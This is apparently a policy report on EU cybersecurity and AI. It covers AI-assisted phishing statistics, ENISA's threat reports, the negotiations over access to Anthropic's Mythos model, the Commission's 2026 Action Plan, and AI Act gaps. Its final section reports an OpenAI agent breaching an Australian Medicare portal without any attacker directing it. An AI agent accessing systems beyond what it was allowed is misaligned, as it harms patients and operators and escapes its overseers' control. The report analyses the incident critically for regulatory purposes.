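The summary of the same report states that AI-supported phishing reportedly made up more than 80% of observed social engineering worldwide by early 2025. Social engineering is any attack on a system that works by deceiving people, including through phone calls and fake websites.

In the main text, the 80% refers more narrowly to the share of phishing emails identified between September 2024 and February 2025 that used AI "to some extent". A footnote attributes the figure to KnowBe4, a company that sells email security and staff training. The figure does not come from ENISA's 4,875 incidents.

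KnowBe4's *Phishing Threat Trends Report* (2025) gives the exact figure as 82.6%, based on emails caught by the company's own filter. It doesn't explain how the company detected AI or what counted as using it. A criminal who used a chatbot to correct the spelling of an old email might count the same as one whose software wrote a personal message to each victim. Because the data come from one email product, the figure is weak evidence about phishing worldwide and doesn't cover phone scams.

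A few months later, another security company, Barracuda, published a better-documented estimate in *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), which describes a study with Columbia University and the University of Chicago. The researchers assumed that people had written nearly all emails sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so they could use those emails to check how often their detector wrongly flagged human writing as AI-written. They estimated that by April 2025, AI wrote at least 51% of spam but only about 14% of emails in which a fraudster poses as a manager or supplier to obtain a payment.

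The two studies don't contradict each other, because spam and phishing are different categories. But the gap between 51% and 14% suggests that a single percentage for all malicious email means little. Neither study's headline figure measures whether AI made the emails more successful, which matters more than how many it wrote. The Commission's Action Plan later repeated ENISA's description of AI as a "defining element of the threat landscape" but left out the 80% figure.

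### The 2026 reports

ENISA (2026) published the next edition on 22 September. It covers 8,257 incidents from 2025, as Pogorelec reports in *Europe’s technology backbone is becoming a cyber target* (2026). DDoS attacks fell to 51.3% of the total, and unauthorised access made up 39.5%.

The shares work out to about 870 intrusions in the first edition and 3,260 cases of unauthorised access in the second. The second figure is nearly four times the first, but the two are hard to compare because the categories have different names, the periods overlap by six months, and ENISA may have collected more reports for the second edition. The figures don't show how many of the intruders used AI.

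ENISA found that criminals, state-linked groups and propagandists had continued to build AI into their operations, and in *Exploring the evolution of the cyber threat landscape* it expects them to use new models more. But the data end in December 2025, four months before Anthropic announced Mythos, so they can't show what the latest models have changed.

A further assessment in November covers 2025 and 2026. In *European cyber security watchdog*, Kitson (2026) reports that ENISA rated the threat level as "substantial" and named geopolitics and advances in AI as its two main causes. Euronews' *AI is industrialising cyberattacks, says EU cybersecurity agency* (2026) adds that AI is shortening the time it takes to exploit vulnerabilities. Defences have also improved, and EconoTimes' *EU Cybersecurity Posture Improves, but Threat Level Remains Substantial* (2026) gives the member states' average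 cybersecurity score as 71.53 out of 100.

### The dispute over access to Mythos

Anthropic gave Mythos to selected organisations through its Project Glasswing programme so they could repair important software before similar models became widely available. The first partners were mainly American and included government agencies, companies and several banks, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. The UK's AI Security Institute could also test the model, but no EU institution could.

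European power companies and hospitals run much of the same software as American banks, so they would benefit from fixes made elsewhere. But they could not use Mythos on their own systems, and EU authorities could not check Anthropic's statements about it.

The Commission had little leverage. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that Anthropic turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A week later, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model.

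Anthropic and the Commission met in San Francisco on 29 May, after which the company invited the Commission to arrange access to its Mythos model for ENISA, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported the decision on 1 June. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reported that the two sides still had to agree on how to keep the access secure. According to heise online, they also had to settle how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used the model. This concern was reasonable, because an agency that asks a company's model to search its software for flaws may reveal those flaws to the company.

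The US government then imposed export controls on Anthropic's advanced models and later lifted them, according to *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Bertuzzi wrote in July that ENISA already had restricted access to Mythos, but later reports suggest it gained access in September. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed on 10 September that Anthropic had granted ENISA access to the successor model, Mythos 5. ENISA had already received a specialised OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Cyber.

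The agency began testing Mythos 5 alongside OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that month, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. By then Anthropic had a newer version, 5.1, which ENISA did not get, as Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports.

### What the model could do

Outside evidence supports much of Anthropic's account. According to Bertuzzi, American security agencies reported in June that Mythos had found exploitable vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government systems within a few hours. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence the same month in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in Mythos's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but could not tell how much better Mythos was in practice at finding them.

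An attacker might notice that a program crashes when a file name is too long, then exploit this flaw by writing a file name that makes the program run their commands. Exploiting a flaw often takes more skill than finding one, so a model that can do it gives an unskilled criminal more help than a model that can only find flaws.

The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos* reports that Mythos found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities previously unknown to the software's makers. Most of the known flaws seem to remain unfixed. In November, Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) covered a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4% of the total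 had a recorded fix.

### The Action Plan of July 2026

The European Commission presented its Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence, COM(2026) 577, on 7 July. The plan has three pillars and nine key actions.

| Pillar | Key action | Due |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safe and accessible advanced AI | EU capacity to evaluate AI models | 2027 |
| | Blueprint for structured access | Fourth quarter of 2026 |
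| | Secure testing platform | Fourth quarter of 2026 |
| 2. Preparing for AI-powered attacks | ENISA guidance and recommendations | From third quarter of 2026 |
| | Updated handling of vulnerabilities | From third quarter of 2026 |
| | Pilot campaign to secure open-source software | Fourth quarter of 2026 |
| 3. European AI for cybersecurity | Grand Challenge on repairing vulnerabilities with AI | Fourth quarter of 2026 |
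| | Computing power for testing and training models | No date |
| | Training modules for security staff | Fourth quarter of 2026 |

ENISA's July recommendations on machine-speed threats are the clearest result so far. Neither the Commission nor ENISA appears to have announced the finished blueprint or opened the testing platform by early December. They also don't appear to have announced the completion of the other three actions due in the fourth quarter, though that deadline is still some weeks away. ENISA gained access to Mythos 5 through separate negotiations, not through the blueprint.

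The evaluation capacity would test advanced models for dangerous abilities, including before release. Most of the leading organisations that do such testing are outside the EU. The new body would advise companies and inform the AI Office, but it would not certify that a model complies with the law.

It may have trouble getting models to test. Bertuzzi reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have preferred evaluations by the UK institute, which has no regulatory power, and that technology companies dispute whether the AI Act's rules apply before a model launches. Under the code of practice for general-purpose models, companies must give the AI Office any available outside evaluation, so they may hesitate to invite an evaluator whose findings could lead to an investigation.

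The blueprint addresses the problem that the Mythos dispute exposed. It will set out which European organisations should get access to models with strong hacking abilities, what security they need, and how companies can give them early notice of planned access programmes. It should also include a contingency plan in case a company or a foreign government withdraws access, which the American export controls showed could happen. The blueprint will be guidance and will not create new obligations for AI companies.

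The testing platform, run by ENISA and the JRC, will let organisations try out AI on simulated networks without endangering real ones. For instance, a grid operator could check whether a model finds an intruder in a copy of its control system. Participants must arrange their own access to a model and cover their own costs, so the platform won't help a hospital if no AI company has given it access.

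### Repairing software faster

The second pillar is less noticeable but may matter more. When a software company releases a security update, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. Suppose a hospital installs an update 30 days after its release. If attackers need 20 days to develop a working attack from the update, the hospital is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts those 20 days to one, the hospital is exposed for 29.

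The Commission therefore wants critical organisations to install updates sooner and asks for EU-wide guidance on which flaws to repair first. Organisations sometimes have good reason to wait. A hospital has to check that an update won't stop a scanner from working, and some machines can only be updated when nobody needs them.

Open-source software gets special attention, because almost all products contain some and volunteers often maintain it. In the pilot campaign, governments and companies would sponsor individual projects by lending them staff, AI models or tools. The Grand Challenge has the related aim of producing an AI system that helps security teams repair flaws as well as find them, and VulnCheck's count suggests that repair is the right thing to work on.

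For the third pillar, the Commission cites €200 million in research funding for cybersecurity and AI under the current EU budget. It estimates that building European models that match American ones would require hundreds of billions of euros, much of it private. The two sums serve different purposes, but given the gap between them, the EU is unlikely to stop depending on foreign models soon.

### Recommendations and existing law

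Critics whom Bertuzzi quotes or summarises saw the plan as a typical EU reflex to produce paperwork, and he concludes that the Commission had little to offer beyond recommendations and negotiations with American companies. The table partly supports his conclusion, since none of the nine actions obliges an AI company to do anything.

The Commission responds that the obligations already exist in the AI Act, the Cyber Resilience Act, NIS2 and DORA, and argues that this framework, "if implemented effectively, is robust to technological and threat developments". The argument has some merit. A hospital with good backups, few unnecessary access rights and prompt updates is better protected whether a person or an AI model is attacking it, and a new law would take years to pass.

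But much of the framework the Commission relies on does not yet bind the companies it was written for. The plan calls on member states to transpose NIS2 into national law urgently. The Cyber Resilience Act's design requirements and the AI Act's postponed high-risk duties start in December 2027 at the earliest.

Existing law also does not settle who may use a restricted model. The AI Act lets the AI Office demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, but does not give a Portuguese water company, for example, the right to use the model to search for flaws in its pumps. The blueprint is meant to fill that gap, but companies will not have to follow it. A binding right of access would add users, and each one is another possible route for theft or misuse.

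### Misuse as a systemic risk

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist tampering, so it does little about attacks carried out with AI. If a criminal uses a coding assistant to find a way into a hospital's server, nobody has tampered with the assistant, and the assistant is probably not a high-risk system.

The Act deals with such misuse mainly at the level of the model, through the Article 55 duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, including large-scale cyberattacks. A provider can block suspicious accounts, limit who can use the model or train it to refuse certain requests.

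The EU's code of practice lists releasing a model in stages as one possible safeguard, and Anthropic's Project Glasswing in April was a release of this kind. The Commission accepts in the Action Plan that safety may justify restricting access, and objects mainly to the unclear way companies choose who gets it.

Restrictions also lose their value as other models catch up. Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) that downloadable models trail the best closed ones by six to seven months in this field. On that estimate, holding back a model gives defenders about half a year to fix vulnerabilities before criminals can download a comparable model and use it without a provider's controls.

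The attacker remains liable under criminal law, and a 2013 EU directive requires member states to criminalise intentional break-ins into computer systems. Criminal liability helps only if the police can identify the attacker and bring them to court.

### The Medicare breach

These rules are written for cases where somebody wants to do harm. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without any outside attacker directing it. Nobody told the Australian government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

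EU law does not govern an Australian portal, but if the same thing happened to a health insurer in the EU, several laws would come close to covering it.

| Rule | Why it might apply | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15(5), cybersecurity | An AI system was involved in a breach | No third party attacked the agent |
| AI Act, Article 15(4), robustness | The agent misbehaved without an attacker | The duty covers only high-risk systems |
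| AI Act, Article 55 | Cyberattacks and loss of control are systemic risks | A breach with minor effects may not be a serious incident |
| Cyber Resilience Act | The portal's software may have had a flaw | The duty to report exploited flaws presupposes a malicious actor |
| NIS2 and GDPR | The insurer must protect its systems and report breaches | It can report only what it knows about |

As with the Hugging Face intrusion, the duty in Article 55 to mitigate systemic risks fits best. The provider should treat such a breach as evidence about its model even if little damage resulted. The same model may be running in thousands of other places, so the provider should not ignore a minor breach on the grounds that it is far from large-scale harm and therefore not "systemic".

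The duty to report is less certain. Article 55 covers serious incidents, and an authority might not count a breach with minor effects as serious. It would have a stronger case for doing so if the agent had read patients' records, because breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, such as data protection rules, can also count as serious.

The Cybersecurity Act's definition of a cyber threat does not require an attacker, so it would cover the event more easily. But it includes no guidance on what an AI company should do when its own agent is the cause.

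The three months of silence in Australia point to a practical gap. The GDPR normally gives an insurer 72 hours to report a personal data breach, and NIS2 sets a 24-hour deadline for a first warning, but both periods start only when the organisation becomes aware of the incident. If the agent left no obvious traces, the AI company might be the only one that knows, and Article 55 does not expressly require it to warn the insurer, even though only the insurer could fix the vulnerability and tell its patients.
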